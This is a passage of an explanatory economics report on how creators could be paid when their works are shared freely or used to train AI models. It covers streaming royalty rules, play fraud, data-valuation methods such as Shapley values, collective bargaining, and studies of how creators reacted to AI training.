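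### Two plans for music

Around 2000, people began sharing music files online without paying, and record companies sued the services that helped them. In *Impose a Noncommercial Use Levy to Allow Free P2P File-Swapping and Remixing*, Netanel (2002) proposed making this sharing legal in return for a levy on internet access, copying devices and blank discs. Associations of copyright owners would negotiate the rate with the companies that sold these products, and an arbitration board would set it if they could not agree. Copyright owners would divide the money according to how often people downloaded and used their works, including versions that other people had altered.

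*Promises to Keep* (Fisher, 2004) estimated the cost of a similar plan in the United States. Musicians and film-makers would register their works with the Copyright Office and put a registration number in each file name. Fisher estimated that legal sharing would cost copyright owners about $1.7 billion in the first year, or about $2.4 billion after adding administration and inflation. An 11.8 percent levy on broadband, blank CDs, music players and recording devices would cover the total, costing the average broadband subscriber $5.36 a month.

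Fisher rejected paying creators the full value of their work, which is the optimal reward in Shavell and van Ypersele's model. He thought this would cost far too much and draw too many people into entertainment and away from jobs such as teaching, where nobody earns the full value of what they do. He preferred to start by keeping creators' total income about the same and using counts of use only to divide it.

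Downloads are a poor measure of how often a work is used. AT&T researchers studied about 8,000 songs that students at Oberlin College downloaded in 1999. More than half of the songs were never played to the end, and fewer than 10 percent were played more than four times. Fisher therefore wanted to count complete plays, using software that would record what a large sample of volunteers listened to.

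A sample of listeners estimates the audience for hits well but the audience for obscure songs badly. If one listener in 100,000 plays a song, a sample of 10,000 people has about a 90 percent chance of missing it. If the sample includes one of those listeners, it makes the song's audience look ten times larger than it is.

### What a count leaves out

Suppose the valley's water authority adds $11 a year to each of 1,000 water bills and makes local publications free. Every household downloads a planting calendar once, and 100 of them also download the groundwater report. The authority divides the $11,000 equally among the 1,100 downloads, so each download earns its author $10.

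| Publication | Cost to produce | Downloads | Total value to readers | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groundwater report | $6,000 | 100 | $9,600 | $1,000 |
| Planting calendar | $200 | 1,000 | $2,000 | $10,000 |

Paying by the download earns the report and the calendar the same amount per download, though a download is worth $96 on average for the report and $2 for the calendar. Fisher described playing the trumpeter Roy Hargrove as background music and giving the saxophonist Branford Marsalis his full attention, a difference that equal play counts would hide. He still thought counts would work fairly well for music, because people replay the songs they like. They work less well for films, which people usually watch once, and probably even less well for a report that a farmer reads once to learn whether a well is safe.

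Payment by use also doesn't depend on what each publication cost. The hydrologist would lose $5,000, and so would not write the report, while the calendar's author would receive 50 times what the calendar cost. Market prices don't depend directly on a work's cost either, but a farmer who needs the report can pay more than $10 for it. Paying authors whatever they spent would give them no reason to spend less.

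Paying by download count also rewards near copies, as sales do. If half the households switched to a second planting calendar much like the first, its author would receive $5,000 that would otherwise have gone to the first author. If those 500 households downloaded both calendars instead of switching, the payment per download would fall to about $6.88, and the hydrologist would receive $688. Because the fund is fixed, each additional download of one work reduces the payment for every other work.

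Free downloads are also easy to fake. The hydrologist could write a short program that downloads the report another 1,100 times. The report would then have 1,200 of 2,200 downloads and earn $6,000, which is what it cost to produce. An author who sells copies gains nothing by buying them, because the money is the author's own. Shavell and van Ypersele saw the same problem with medicines. If the reward for each pill is more than the pill costs to make, the inventor can profit by buying pills. They suggested that the government could police such purchases, but policing downloads is much harder. Fisher had hoped to ignore repeated downloads to the same internet address, until the programmer Aaron Swartz pointed out that a student at MIT could use any of the university's 16.5 million addresses.

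### The case for counting

Fisher discussed several of these faults but still chose to pay creators by counts of use. Adjusting the counts for merit would require somebody to judge merit, and he feared that officials would censor works or favour their friends. Musicians and film-makers can also learn from the counts what audiences want. A poor listener's favourite song counts as much as a rich listener's, whereas in a market people who can pay more have more influence.

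Fisher considered letting listeners vote on who should receive the money, so they could reward the music they cared about most. But few listeners bothered to rate songs online, and some might vote for a cause instead of a song, as the law professor Eugene Volokh had warned. Fisher imagined a listener giving a whole share to the National Rifle Association for owning "The Second Amendment Blues". He also considered paying more for kinds of music with expensive concert tickets, such as opera, but officials would then have to decide how to classify each recording. The only adjustment he accepted for individual works was to pay more for longer ones.

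Paying creators by sales should also discourage useless work. Shavell and van Ypersele argued that a government need not fear claims from inventors of worthless products, because nobody would buy them. That holds for a pill that costs a dollar to make, because buyers must still pay for it. A free download shows only that somebody thought a work might be worth a click. Playing a song to the end is better evidence, since it takes a few minutes of the listener's time.

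Paying creators by use probably does the least harm when works are similar in length and production cost and people return to their favourites. Songs fit this description better than most kinds of information, and streaming services have divided revenue according to play counts for more than 15 years.

### How streaming services share the money

Services such as Spotify divide their subscribers' flat fees in two main ways:

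- **Pro-rata:** the service puts all the subscriptions into one pool and gives each artist a share equal to their share of all plays.
- **User-centric:** the service divides each subscriber's payment among the artists that subscriber played.

Suppose two subscribers each pay $10 a month and the service keeps none of it. In one month, the first plays a folk singer 20 times and the second plays a pop star 180 times. Under the pro-rata rule each play earns 10 cents, so the folk singer receives $2 and the pop star $18. Under the user-centric rule each artist receives $10. Pro-rata sharing favours artists whose fans listen a lot, partly at the expense of people who listen to little music.

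*Anonymized risk sharing* (2022), a mathematical paper, reports that most platforms use the pro-rata rule, and offers a theoretical justification for the user-centric one. *Revenue sharing at music streaming platforms* (2023) also finds strong arguments for user-centric sharing, and concludes that pro-rata sharing made sense when services could not divide the money by individual listener.

Which rule is fairer depends partly on what a subscription buys. A fan who plays 180 songs uses the service more than one who plays 20, and the pro-rata rule gives the heavier listener's choices more weight. But the lighter listener paid the same $10 and may care just as much about the folk singer.

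Moreau, Wikström and colleagues (2024), in *Alternative payment models in the music streaming market*, simulated changes to the payment rule using data on 890 million plays by 154,505 users of a French service. They found that user-centric sharing would move money away from rap and hip-hop, superstars and new releases. They also found that an "artist-centric" system, meant to pay professional artists more, would not significantly increase their pay.

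*Expectation Meets Reality* (Jensen and Wikström, 2025) reached a similar conclusion about such adjustments. It tested five alternatives on 160,000 users of a French service and found that recent changes by two platforms had moved very little money. Rules with a clear principle for dividing money generally achieved their goals better than rules meant to help a particular group of artists. Some alternatives gave more to artists with loyal fans, while others worked against their stated aims.

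Estimates of the money a full switch would move are much larger. *How Many Music Streams Does It Take to Earn a Dollar?* used data from 3,326 people and estimated that it would move nearly €170 million a year at Spotify. SoundCloud introduced user-centric payments for independent artists in 2021, which the MBJ's *The New Model of Artist Remuneration* describes as a way to treat emerging artists more fairly. A ProMusik study of that system, summarised in Nialler9's *New report says user centric streaming models may not be fairer*, found that more than a quarter of streaming revenue would go to different artist profiles, or €161 million a year in Germany alone. About 19 percent of profiles could at least double their income. SoundCloud's system covers only independent artists on one platform, so the figure for Germany is uncertain.

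These studies show who would gain or lose if people kept listening to the same music, but not whether musicians would make different music or whether some would leave a service that paid them less. *On click-fraud under pro-rata revenue sharing rule* (2026) cites a 2022 analysis in which both the platform and the artists can prefer pro-rata sharing, even though some users subsidise others' favourites.

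User-centric sharing would not help the hydrologist either. In the valley, 900 households would give their whole $11 to the calendar, and the 100 that used both publications would split theirs equally. The report would earn $550, less than the $1,000 it earned before. Under this rule, every household distributes the same amount, but a download worth $96 to a household still counts the same as one worth $2 to it.

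### Faked plays

User-centric sharing makes cheating less profitable. Suppose 1,000 honest subscribers each pay $10 a month and play 500 songs. A cheat opens an account for $10 and plays his own three-minute song day and night, 14,400 times in 30 days. If the service keeps nothing, he receives about $280 under pro-rata sharing. Under user-centric sharing he can get back only his own $10. He could still profit by taking over other people's accounts and playing his song on them, because he would then receive their payments.

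*On click-fraud under pro-rata revenue sharing rule* finds that the user-centric rule meets several formal requirements for resisting fraud that the pro-rata rule does not. The paper still defends pro-rata sharing, arguing that services can overcome this weakness. It considers mixtures of the two rules and a Spotify policy that pays for a song only after the song passes a threshold. Giving the two rules equal weight would reduce the cheat's profit but not remove it, since he would still receive about $145 for his $10.

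Fisher suggested counting no more than three plays of a song per listener per day. The cheat's song would then earn about $1.80 a month. But he could upload 160 songs and play each three times a day to earn $280 again. A threshold that each song must reach before it earns anything makes this harder, but it also takes money from genuine songs with small audiences. Paying websites for each page an AI system fetches could create a similar temptation to generate traffic.

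This report has little solid evidence of how common such fraud is. Royalty Exchange, a marketplace for music royalties, describes the Bulgarian playlist scam, which it says took an estimated $1 million from legitimate artists. Under pro-rata sharing, a loss like this falls on every artist in the pool, including those whose listeners never played the fake songs.

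## What is one more work worth to an AI model?

A streaming service can count uses because people play songs one at a time. An AI company trains a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, by feeding it millions of documents and adjusting its internal settings, called parameters, until it predicts text well. The model uses those parameters to write every answer, so the company can't tell by counting which documents helped. It could instead pay each author for the work's marginal contribution, which is how much adding that work improves the model.

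Suppose a developer trains on n equally useful works, and the model's value, in some unit of money, is

V(n) = √n

With 10,000 works the model is worth 100. Without any one of them it would be worth √9,999, so each work adds about 0.005, one part in 20,000 of the total. Yet the developer would lose the whole 100 if all the authors withdrew.

Paying each author 0.005 would cost the developer 50, half of the works' total value. The first work added 1 and the hundredth added 0.05, but because the works are interchangeable, every author receives only what the ten-thousandth added. If the value is ln(1 + n) instead, the gains shrink faster. The total is then about 9.2 and the last work adds 0.0001, so the payments come to 1, about a ninth of the total. In general, the fraction of the value paid out roughly equals the percentage by which the model's value rises when the collection grows by 1 percent.

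In the extreme case, two documents in the collection are identical. Removing either one changes nothing, so each has a marginal contribution of zero, even if their content is essential to the model.

### How quickly the gains shrink

Researchers describe how models improve with data through scaling laws, formulas that they fit to the results of many training runs. The best known, the Chinchilla law from Google DeepMind, has the form

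error = E + a × m^(−α) + b × d^(−β)

Here m is the number of parameters, d is the amount of training text, E is the error that remains however large m and d become, and the other letters are fitted constants. Bilmes, Bhatt and Das (2026), in *How Much Is a Dataset Worth?*, proved that this law and two later variants imply diminishing returns, meaning that a document never adds more to a collection than it would to a part of that collection.

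In *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, Jones and Tonetti (2019) estimated β for image recognition from experiments by Google and Facebook. Their estimates ranged from 0.033 to 0.143 and averaged 0.082. At that average, doubling the number of images cuts the error rate by less than 6 percent, and adding one image to 300 million cuts it by about three parts in ten billion. In the Google experiments, the gains continued even at 300 million images.

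These formulas treat all data of a given type as equally useful. Bilmes and colleagues tested that assumption on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, by training models on subsets that all had the same number of photographs in each category. Small, well-chosen subsets gave better results than large, badly chosen ones at every training budget, but randomly chosen subsets of the same size performed almost identically to one another. At least for photographs, then, size is a fair guide to a subset's value only if the subset was chosen at random. Jones and Tonetti cite a similar result from Amazon, where sales forecasts for a product improved with the square root of the number of weeks of data on it but hardly improved with data on more products in the same category.

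### Two ways to divide the total

The 0.005 in the example is a leave-one-out value, the usual way to state a marginal contribution:

leave-one-out value of work i = V(all works) − V(all works except i)

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, is an average of marginal contributions. A work's Shapley value is the amount it adds when it joins the collection, averaged over every possible order in which the works could join one at a time.

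Suppose a model for farmers can use the groundwater report, an exact copy that somebody else published, and a soil survey. The first version of the report the model uses adds $6,000 of value, and the second adds nothing. The survey always adds $4,000.

| Order of joining | Report adds | Copy adds | Survey adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report, copy, survey | $6,000 | $0 | $4,000 |
| Report, survey, copy | $6,000 | $0 | $4,000 |
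| Survey, report, copy | $6,000 | $0 | $4,000 |
| Copy, report, survey | $0 | $6,000 | $4,000 |
| Copy, survey, report | $0 | $6,000 | $4,000 |
| Survey, copy, report | $0 | $6,000 | $4,000 |
| **Shapley value** | $3,000 | $3,000 | $4,000 |
| **Leave-one-out value** | $0 | $0 | $4,000 |

Shapley values always add up to the total, here $10,000, while the leave-one-out values add up to only $4,000. Leave-one-out values can also add up to more than the total. If a table of well readings and a map of the wells are useless apart, removing either destroys the value of both, so each author could claim all of it. The Shapley value would give each author half. Kremer found the same overcounting with patents that are worth more together.

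With 10,000 equal works and a value of √n, each work's Shapley value is 0.01, twice its leave-one-out value. Paying Shapley values can encourage people to produce too many works, even though it looks fairer. Suppose each work costs 0.01 to produce and has no other use. The best number is then 2,500, where the last work adds about what it cost. Together, those works are worth 50 and cost 25. If the developer pays Shapley values, a newcomer to those 2,500 works receives almost 0.02 but adds only about 0.01 to the model's value, so the other half comes out of the other authors' payments. New authors keep joining until there are 10,000 works, which are worth 100 and cost 100, leaving no net gain. Leave-one-out payments would stop the growth at 2,500.

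The Shapley value also rewards copying. In the table, the copier takes $3,000 that the hydrologist would otherwise have received. If the copier publishes four more copies under other names, the copier's share rises to $5,000 and the hydrologist's falls to $1,000. A developer who pays Shapley values therefore has to find and remove duplicates first, and near copies are harder to find than exact ones.

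### Measuring contributions in a large model

An exact leave-one-out value for each of 10,000 works would take 10,000 additional training runs. An exact Shapley value requires the model's value for every possible subset of the works, and the number of subsets has more than 3,000 digits. Even comparing one model trained with a work to one trained without it is difficult, because two training runs on the same data can produce slightly different models, and that random difference may be larger than the effect of one work.

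Researchers therefore use approximations. Some train on documents in a sample of random orders and average the gains. Others use influence functions, which estimate from the finished model how its parameters would have changed without a given document. In 2024 Wang and colleagues proposed In-Run Data Shapley, which avoids retraining by calculating contributions while the model trains:

1. Training proceeds in many small steps. In each step, every document in a small batch pushes the parameters in the direction that would make the model predict that document better.
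2. The developer also works out which direction would most improve the model on a separate set of test questions.
3. A document earns credit for the step to the extent that its push points in the test direction, and loses credit if it points the opposite way.
4. The document's score is the sum of its credits over all steps.

Document i's credit for one step is about r × (gᵢ · g), where r is the size of the step, gᵢ is the document's push and g is the test direction. For small steps these credits add up, so each document's Shapley value for the step is its own credit. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) adapts the method to Adam, a common procedure for training large models.

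The scores are specific to one training run and one set of test questions. A copy used late in training may score low because the model has already learned its content. If the test questions are all about mathematics, most novels will score close to zero.

Checking such scores properly would require the retraining that the methods are meant to avoid. *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* (2026) explains that researchers instead check whether the scores help with practical tasks, such as selecting good training data or tracing the origin of a fact. A method can pass these tests without being accurate enough to decide what an author should earn. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) adds that the examples that have influenced a model most so far are not necessarily the best to train it on next.

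Newer methods can handle larger collections, partly by estimating value less precisely. *GRASP* (2026) predicts which of several large subsets of training data would be most useful, without valuing individual documents. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) measures contributions on a much simpler model and uses a scaling law to estimate them for a large one, but warns that the results may not carry over. *From Scraping to Ethical Sharing* (2026), published on the OECD's AI website, still describes payment by measured contribution as impractical at scale.

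### Prices from the training recipe

Weyl and Castro Fernandez argue in *How AI Companies Can Pay Fair Rates for the Content They Need* that developers already have the information needed to set prices. One source is the data mixture, the proportions in which a developer combines different types of text. A developer who gives journalism more weight than social media comments presumably considers it more useful. The other is scaling laws, which help estimate how much of a model's total value comes from data. The scaling laws would determine the total payment, and the mixture would determine how to divide it among types of content.

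This method takes much less computation than scoring every document, but it doesn't quite measure the value of a new work. According to *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, developers can usefully repeat scarce text 15 to 20 times during training, although each repetition adds less. If a developer repeats an archive of medical articles 15 times, that choice shows what a fifteenth reading is worth compared with ordinary text. A new medical article would probably be worth more. The method also sets the same rate for every article in the archive, so an original and a near copy earn equal amounts.

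The total depends on how much money a technical improvement is worth, which scaling laws do not measure. If a model's value is inversely proportional to its error rate, Jones and Tonetti's average estimate implies that paying for data at its marginal contribution would take about 8 percent of that value. If value is instead inversely proportional to the cube of the error rate, so that halving the error makes the model eight times as valuable, the figure is about 25 percent. Jones and Tonetti did not use the machine-learning results to set data's importance in their own model, because they did not know how to convert technical improvements into economic value.

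### Evidence on single books

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a lawsuit over Meta's use of pirated books for training, an expert witness for Meta estimated that one book changed a model's scores on standard tests by less than 0.06 percent, no more than random variation. Meta had an interest in a low figure, but diminishing returns would also predict one. The small effect of one book does not mean the books were worthless together, just as the 0.005 in the example does not mean all 10,000 works were. Standard tests also measure general abilities, to which any one novel adds little.

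Jia and Nagaraj (2025), in *Cloze Encounters*, measured something closer to what a particular book teaches a model. They gave leading models passages from 12,916 books with a character's name removed and asked them to fill it in. The models did better on books in Books3, a collection of pirated books that developers could have used for training, than on other books. Popular books might be easier to guess and also more likely to be in Books3, so Jia and Nagaraj used patterns in publication years to separate the effect of being in the collection from the effect of popularity.

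The improvement was larger for less popular books, probably because a model can learn about a famous novel from reviews, summaries and quotations. But filling in a name tests what the model remembers, and few customers may want that information. To decide what a book is worth, a developer would need to know how much it improves the answers and how many people ask about it.

### Adding up the developers

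Training data is nonrival, as a report is, so the creation rule requires adding up a work's marginal contributions to every developer's model:

value for AI training = (gain to developer 1) + (gain to developer 2) + … + (gain to developer k)

In the square-root example, suppose the unit of money is $100,000. The last work then adds about $500 in value to one developer's model. If that work is the groundwater report, which costs $6,000, no single developer would pay for it. But if twelve developers can each gain $500, their total gain of $6,000 makes the report worth writing for AI training alone. That total can be too high if developers gain partly by taking customers from each other. It can be too low if customers get more from a better model than they pay for.

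Twelve developers can share a work only if its owner is willing to sell to all of them. In Jones and Tonetti's model, firms collect data as a by-product of selling to consumers, as when a car company records its customers' journeys. A firm that sells its data helps rivals improve and perhaps replace it, so it keeps most of the data to itself. Jones and Tonetti compare skin cancer recognition software trained on one hospital's images with software trained on images from every hospital. The shared version could help doctors everywhere, but each hospital may gain too little from selling its images to provide them.

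Their numerical example compares different rules. Welfare includes both consumption and the loss of privacy when firms use people's data.

| Rule | Share of data that other firms can use | Welfare, compared with the best outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best outcome | 56% | 100% |
| Consumers own the data | 49% | 99.5% |
| Firms own the data | 13% | 92.5% |
| Nobody may sell data | 0% | 39.6% |

Consumers who own their data sell it to many firms because they get paid each time and don't mind if one firm displaces another. They sell slightly too little because firms with market power offer them too low a price. When firms own the data, they use all of it themselves, ignoring people's privacy, but sell too little of it to other firms. This hoarding causes a large loss even though the example assumes steeply diminishing returns to data.

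Jones and Tonetti chose several of the numbers without strong evidence, and say that readers should not treat the example as an estimate for the US economy. The ranking mostly held when they varied how much people value privacy and how strongly data sales threaten a firm. When firm ownership did better, it was by less than 1 percent. The published version, Jones and Tonetti (2020), also concludes that consumer ownership can come close to the best outcome.

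The result depends on consumers being unable to promise to sell to only one firm. An exclusive contract would bring back the hoarding. The model also assumes that data is a free by-product of ordinary consumption. A novelist or hydrologist has to spend money and time before having anything to sell, so the results are better evidence for letting many developers use existing data than for any particular way of paying people to produce more.

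### Bargaining together

A developer loses almost nothing when a single author refuses to license a work, so it has little reason to offer much. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, propose that journalists, researchers, artists and other producers negotiate through organisations that represent them. They draw on the idea of data as labour, which holds that people who produce data are doing work and deserve pay and a say in how companies use it.

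The example with 10,000 works shows how much a group could threaten to take away.

| Share of works withdrawn | Value lost if V(n) = √n | Value lost if V(n) = ln(1 + n) |
|---|---|---|
| One work | 0.005% | 0.001% |
| 10% | 5.1% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 29.3% | 7.5% |
| 90% | 68.4% | 25.0% |
| 99% | 90.0% | 49.9% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

A group therefore can't threaten much until most of the authors have joined, especially if returns diminish quickly. Suppose all 10,000 authors join and split the model's value equally with the developer. If value grows as the square root, they receive 50 in total, the same as if each were paid the marginal contribution of their work. If it grows as the logarithm, they receive 4.6, compared with 1 if paid the marginal contribution. Bargaining together would also help if a powerful buyer could otherwise pay less than the marginal contribution. *Market Design for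 AI* (2026) finds that such a buyer leads authors to put too little effort into good work, and that the effect is strongest for the most original authors.

Developers may also know more than authors about what the data is worth. He, Yang and Zhao (2026), in *Pricing Foundational Models and Pretraining Data in Knowledge Economy*, point out that a developer can test a collection by training models on it, while its owner sees only weak signals of its quality. Arrow's buyer, by contrast, did not know what the information was worth before paying. A single author could not afford to train models to test their work, but an organisation representing thousands of authors could.

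Existing deals mostly reward whoever already controls a large collection. The discussion site Reddit had earned $203 million from data licences by early 2024 but paid nothing to the volunteers who wrote the content, according to *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026). Six of the 73 public deals it found shared revenue with the people who made the data. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2026) counted 24 major deals, seven of which paid the original creators. Journalists at *Le Monde* received 25 percent of the newspaper's revenue from its deal, which Oderinwale and Kazlauskas attribute to the union's bargaining power. Many deals are secret, so these counts may miss some payments.

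A memo that circulated at Anthropic in 2021, and became public in a lawsuit that authors brought against the company, proposed giving data producers a share of a model's profits. RadicalxChange's *Two Radical Ways to Share AI Ownership* (2026) argues that no company can afford to do this alone while its competitors train on the same material for free. RadicalxChange, an advocacy group that Weyl founded and where Prewitt works, wants the United States to let rights holders negotiate jointly and go to binding arbitration if talks fail. American antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, now discourages joint negotiation. Congress made an exception to that law for farm cooperatives in 1922.

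An agreement among authors to withhold their work would be hard to maintain. If 9,900 of the 10,000 authors withdrew, one who broke the agreement would add about 0.05 to the model, ten times what the same work adds when all 10,000 authors supply their work. The temptation to break the agreement therefore grows as the boycott becomes more effective, much as an owner could gain by leaving a patent pool. Developers can also use works in the public domain, text written by other models, and copies they already have, although those copies go out of date.

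The case for one joint price is also weaker here than it was for royalty stacking. Joint pricing lowers the total price when every user needs every owner's piece. Most works in a training collection can replace one another, so a single organisation would usually raise the price, and small developers might be unable to pay it. A fee that rises with a developer's revenue would reduce this problem.

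The organisation would also have to divide the money. The law professor Matthew Sag expects a collective licensing body for language models to fail because nobody can reliably trace which works influenced an answer. He thinks it would mainly pay large rights holders who already have deals. The organisation could avoid tracing by paying members the same amount for every work, or an amount that depends on the type of work. But equal payments would reward anyone who submits many near copies, and payments by type would require members to agree on how much each type is worth.

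## Do people create less when AI trains on their work?

Paying for works that already exist cannot increase their number, however an organisation divides the money it collects from AI developers. Peukert therefore separates the stock of existing works from the flow of new works people produce in each period. Paying for the stock may be fair, but the economic case for payment depends on how much new work people would stop producing without it.

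Developers also need new work because old data loses value. In a field experiment that Peukert cites, personalised news recommendations lost their effect on readers' clicks after a day and a half without fresh data on what those readers had clicked. Novels presumably lose their value as data much more slowly.

Creators might produce less because AI-made works take their customers, or because they resent companies using their work without asking. Payment could make up for lost income, but someone who objects to the use itself may want a way to refuse it. People who upload fewer pictures to one website may still be making just as many and showing them elsewhere.

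### Photographers whose pictures trained AI

In 2020 Unsplash, a free photography website, released 25,000 of its photographs for training commercial AI systems. Peukert and four colleagues compared photographers whose pictures were in the dataset with photographers whose pictures were not. The two groups had behaved alike before the release. Afterward, those in the dataset uploaded about 40 percent fewer new pictures than the others and were more likely to leave the site, according to *How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on*, a summary from Esade, the business school where one of the researchers works. Peukert's 2025 analysis for the European Parliament puts the fall at roughly 20 percent, so its size is uncertain.

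Over three years, the release reduced the variety of new images by about 4 percent and increased repetition by 2.5 percent. These changes are much smaller than the fall in uploads, partly because many of the site's photographers had no work in the dataset.

Competition from AI images cannot explain the early part of the decline, because image generators became widely available only in August 2022. The decline grew larger after that. Lost sales on Unsplash are also an unlikely cause, because the site gave the pictures away, although a free photograph can advertise a photographer's paid work.

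Money still seems to have mattered. Professionals reacted more strongly than amateurs, and photographers in the dataset were three times as likely to join Unsplash+, a service that pays photographers and keeps their pictures out of AI training. But they may have joined for the payment, the protection or both, and the researchers did not ask them which.

### Artists who kept posting on Instagram

DeviantArt is a large website where artists show and sell their work. On 11 November 2022 it launched an AI image generator called DreamUp and included members' art in the training data by default. Artists protested, and two days later the site changed the default to leave their work out.

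*Hiding From Generative AI* (Lin, 2024) compared 4,388 digital artists with 559 makers of jewellery, dolls and other crafts, which AI threatened less. None of them used AI in their own work. After the launch, the digital artists published 21 percent fewer works a month relative to the craft makers.

A second method gave a fall of 12 percent, which was not statistically significant. The craft makers published slightly more after the launch, which widens the gap between the groups. But Lin could not count artists who had already closed their accounts, so the true fall may be larger. Other image generators had appeared in the four months before the launch, so DreamUp may not be the only cause.

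Lin also followed 1,467 of these artists on Instagram. The digital artists among them cut their DeviantArt posts by about 24 percent relative to the craft makers, but their Instagram posts did not change significantly. Lin concludes that they withheld work from DeviantArt but did not make less. The Instagram estimate was a 6 percent fall, with a margin of error from a fall of about 18 percent to a rise of about 8 percent, so a moderate drop in production remains possible. The Unsplash study also found no significant change on Instagram.

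Resentment fits the DeviantArt result better than competition does. Lin found no evidence that AI art was drawing attention away from the other artists, but many of them publicly accused the site of letting AI steal their work. Some may also have feared that AI would imitate them later.

Hongxian Huang, Runshan Fu and Anindya Ghose studied two Chinese art websites in *Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior*. Artists became less active on Lofter after it launched an AI image generator, and more active on Graffiti Kingdom after it banned AI art. In their posts, the artists worried mainly about being replaced, the low quality of AI art and copyright infringement. The researchers think artists were responding more to what each policy suggested about the site's commitment to human artists than to the tool or the ban itself.

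Lin reports that an earlier version of the study put the fall on Lofter at 40 to 50 percent, and that the fall lasted after the site removed the generator. If so, a site that offends its artists may not win them back by reversing its decision. The rise on Graffiti Kingdom is weaker evidence about creation, because some artists may have moved there from other sites. In a 2026 conference summary of the study, Fu says only that the result held "at least in the short term".

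### Losing viewers and buyers to AI images

In October 2022 the company behind NovelAI, a writing tool, launched an image generator that was unusually good at Japanese comic and animation styles. In *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, Kim, Jin and Lee (2026) studied its effect on Pixiv, the largest website for such art, using data on every post. By November, AI had made about 22 percent of new illustrations but only 4 percent of new comics, because the tool could not keep a character looking the same from panel to panel. Over the six months after the launch, posts by established illustrators fell 10.1 percent relative to posts by comic artists.

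Illustrations also received about 30 percent fewer new bookmarks each month relative to comics. Bookmarks matter because artists turn attention into income by selling subscriptions and taking commissions. Bookmarks fell most for franchises that attracted the most AI images. Uploads followed the same pattern, but the evidence was weaker.

The effect varied widely between artists. The most productive 1 percent of illustrators cut their uploads by about 15 percent, while the least productive half uploaded about 7 percent more, perhaps because AI helped them with sketches. Kim and colleagues therefore think earlier studies overstated the average fall in uploads because they followed successful artists. Lin chose artists whom DeviantArt had featured, and the Unsplash study followed photographers whose work the site's editors had selected.

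Illustrators who sold their work apparently reacted more strongly, but this is only weak evidence that income drove the fall. Their 14.3 percent fall, compared with 9.4 percent for other illustrators, is measured against comic artists who sold their work, and those artists uploaded about 12 percent more relative to other comic artists. Compared with their own earlier output, illustrators who sold their work held up slightly better than those who did not.

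A marketplace for stock images, which businesses and journalists license, provides more direct evidence. In December 2022 it began to accept AI-made images if artists labelled them, but kept its ban for some subjects, such as pictures involving brand names. *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) compares subjects where the rules changed with those where they did not. The latest estimates are in *Generative AI & Creative Goods* (Goldberg, 2026).

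| Change after the marketplace accepted AI images | Total | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Images produced | +136% | −15% |
| Active artists | +47% | −29% |
| Sales | +82% | −28% |

The 2025 version reported that images rose 78 percent, active artists 88 percent and sales 39 percent, so the direction of the results is more certain than their size. The method could also exaggerate the fall in images made without AI if some artists moved to subjects where the ban remained.

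Lost income is a convincing explanation here. The marketplace pays artists a third of the net price of each licence and charges the same for every image, so a 28 percent fall in sales probably cut the income of artists who did not use AI by a similar share. But competition from AI images caused the fall in sales, and artists would have faced much the same competition if developers had paid for every picture they trained on.

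The loss of value may be smaller than the loss of images. The quality of images made without AI rose by 2 percent, which suggests that weaker artists left. Buyers also gained from the wider choice, though Goldberg found that the AI images tended to resemble one another. The effect on niche subjects is more worrying, because AI images took them over almost completely.

### When nobody was paid in the first place

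Programmers on the website Stack Overflow answer one another's questions without pay. Peukert cites four studies of such sites and reports that activity declined markedly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Loss of pay can't explain the decline. The most likely reason is that people asked ChatGPT instead of posting their questions, leaving fewer questions to answer.

Programmers who switch to a chatbot probably get help faster. But anyone with the same problem can read an answer on Stack Overflow for free, while a chatbot's answer normally reaches only the person who asked. Programmers lose little when others have already answered the missing question many times. They lose more when it concerns new software, and so do AI developers, who used these answers as training data.

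Paying people for their old answers would not bring the questions back. A developer could instead pay programmers to answer questions that its model gets wrong. The answers would help everyone only if the developer published them, and it has little reason to share them with its rivals.

Payment can also weaken people's own wish to help, as in the research on volunteering and blood donation that Peukert cites. Artists seem to respond differently, since they spend more time on their art when they expect to earn more from it.

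### Opera, long copyrights and Napster

The older evidence on copyright suggests that some payment greatly affects how much people create, but that additional payment far in the future has very little effect. Moser and Giorcelli found a rise in Italian opera after Napoleon's conquests brought French copyright law to parts of the country. According to Peukert, Britain's extension of copyright in 1814 and the American extension of 1998 led to little or no new writing.

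The reason is partly arithmetic. Money that arrives later is worth less today, because people could invest money they have now. If r is the yearly rate of return, $1 a year for T years is worth

(1 − (1 + r)^(−T)) / r

dollars today. The 1998 law extended an author's copyright from 50 to 70 years after death. Suppose a novelist who will live another 30 years writes a book that earns $1 every year, and r is 5 percent. Under the old law, the copyright lasts 80 years and is worth $19.60 today. Under the new one, it lasts 100 years and is worth $19.85, an increase of only 1.3 percent. The first ten years alone are worth $7.72. Most books earn less as they age, so the real gain from an extension is usually even smaller.

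A copyright extension also pays the owners of existing works, but a payment in 1998 could not have led anyone to write another book in 1930. Similarly, paying for past AI training does not encourage new work unless creators take it as a sign that developers will pay for future works too.

The opera and copyright extension examples involve changes in the law, but file sharing reduced income while the law stayed much the same. Several studies that Lin cites found that piracy cut music sales, though others found almost no effect. Joel Waldfogel nevertheless found no significant change in the quality of new recorded music after the file-sharing service Napster appeared. According to Peukert, digital tools were also making music much cheaper to produce and distribute, which may have offset the lost income.

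AI also lowers the cost of producing work. About 11 percent of the artists in Lin's DeviantArt sample used AI, and the established artists who used it published 55 to 60 percent more works. Lower costs could therefore keep the total number of works high even if many people who work without AI give up. But works made with AI would be a poor substitute if later models need human work to learn from. Peukert and Lin both cite research in which models trained repeatedly on AI-made material deteriorated.

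### How much new work a payment buys

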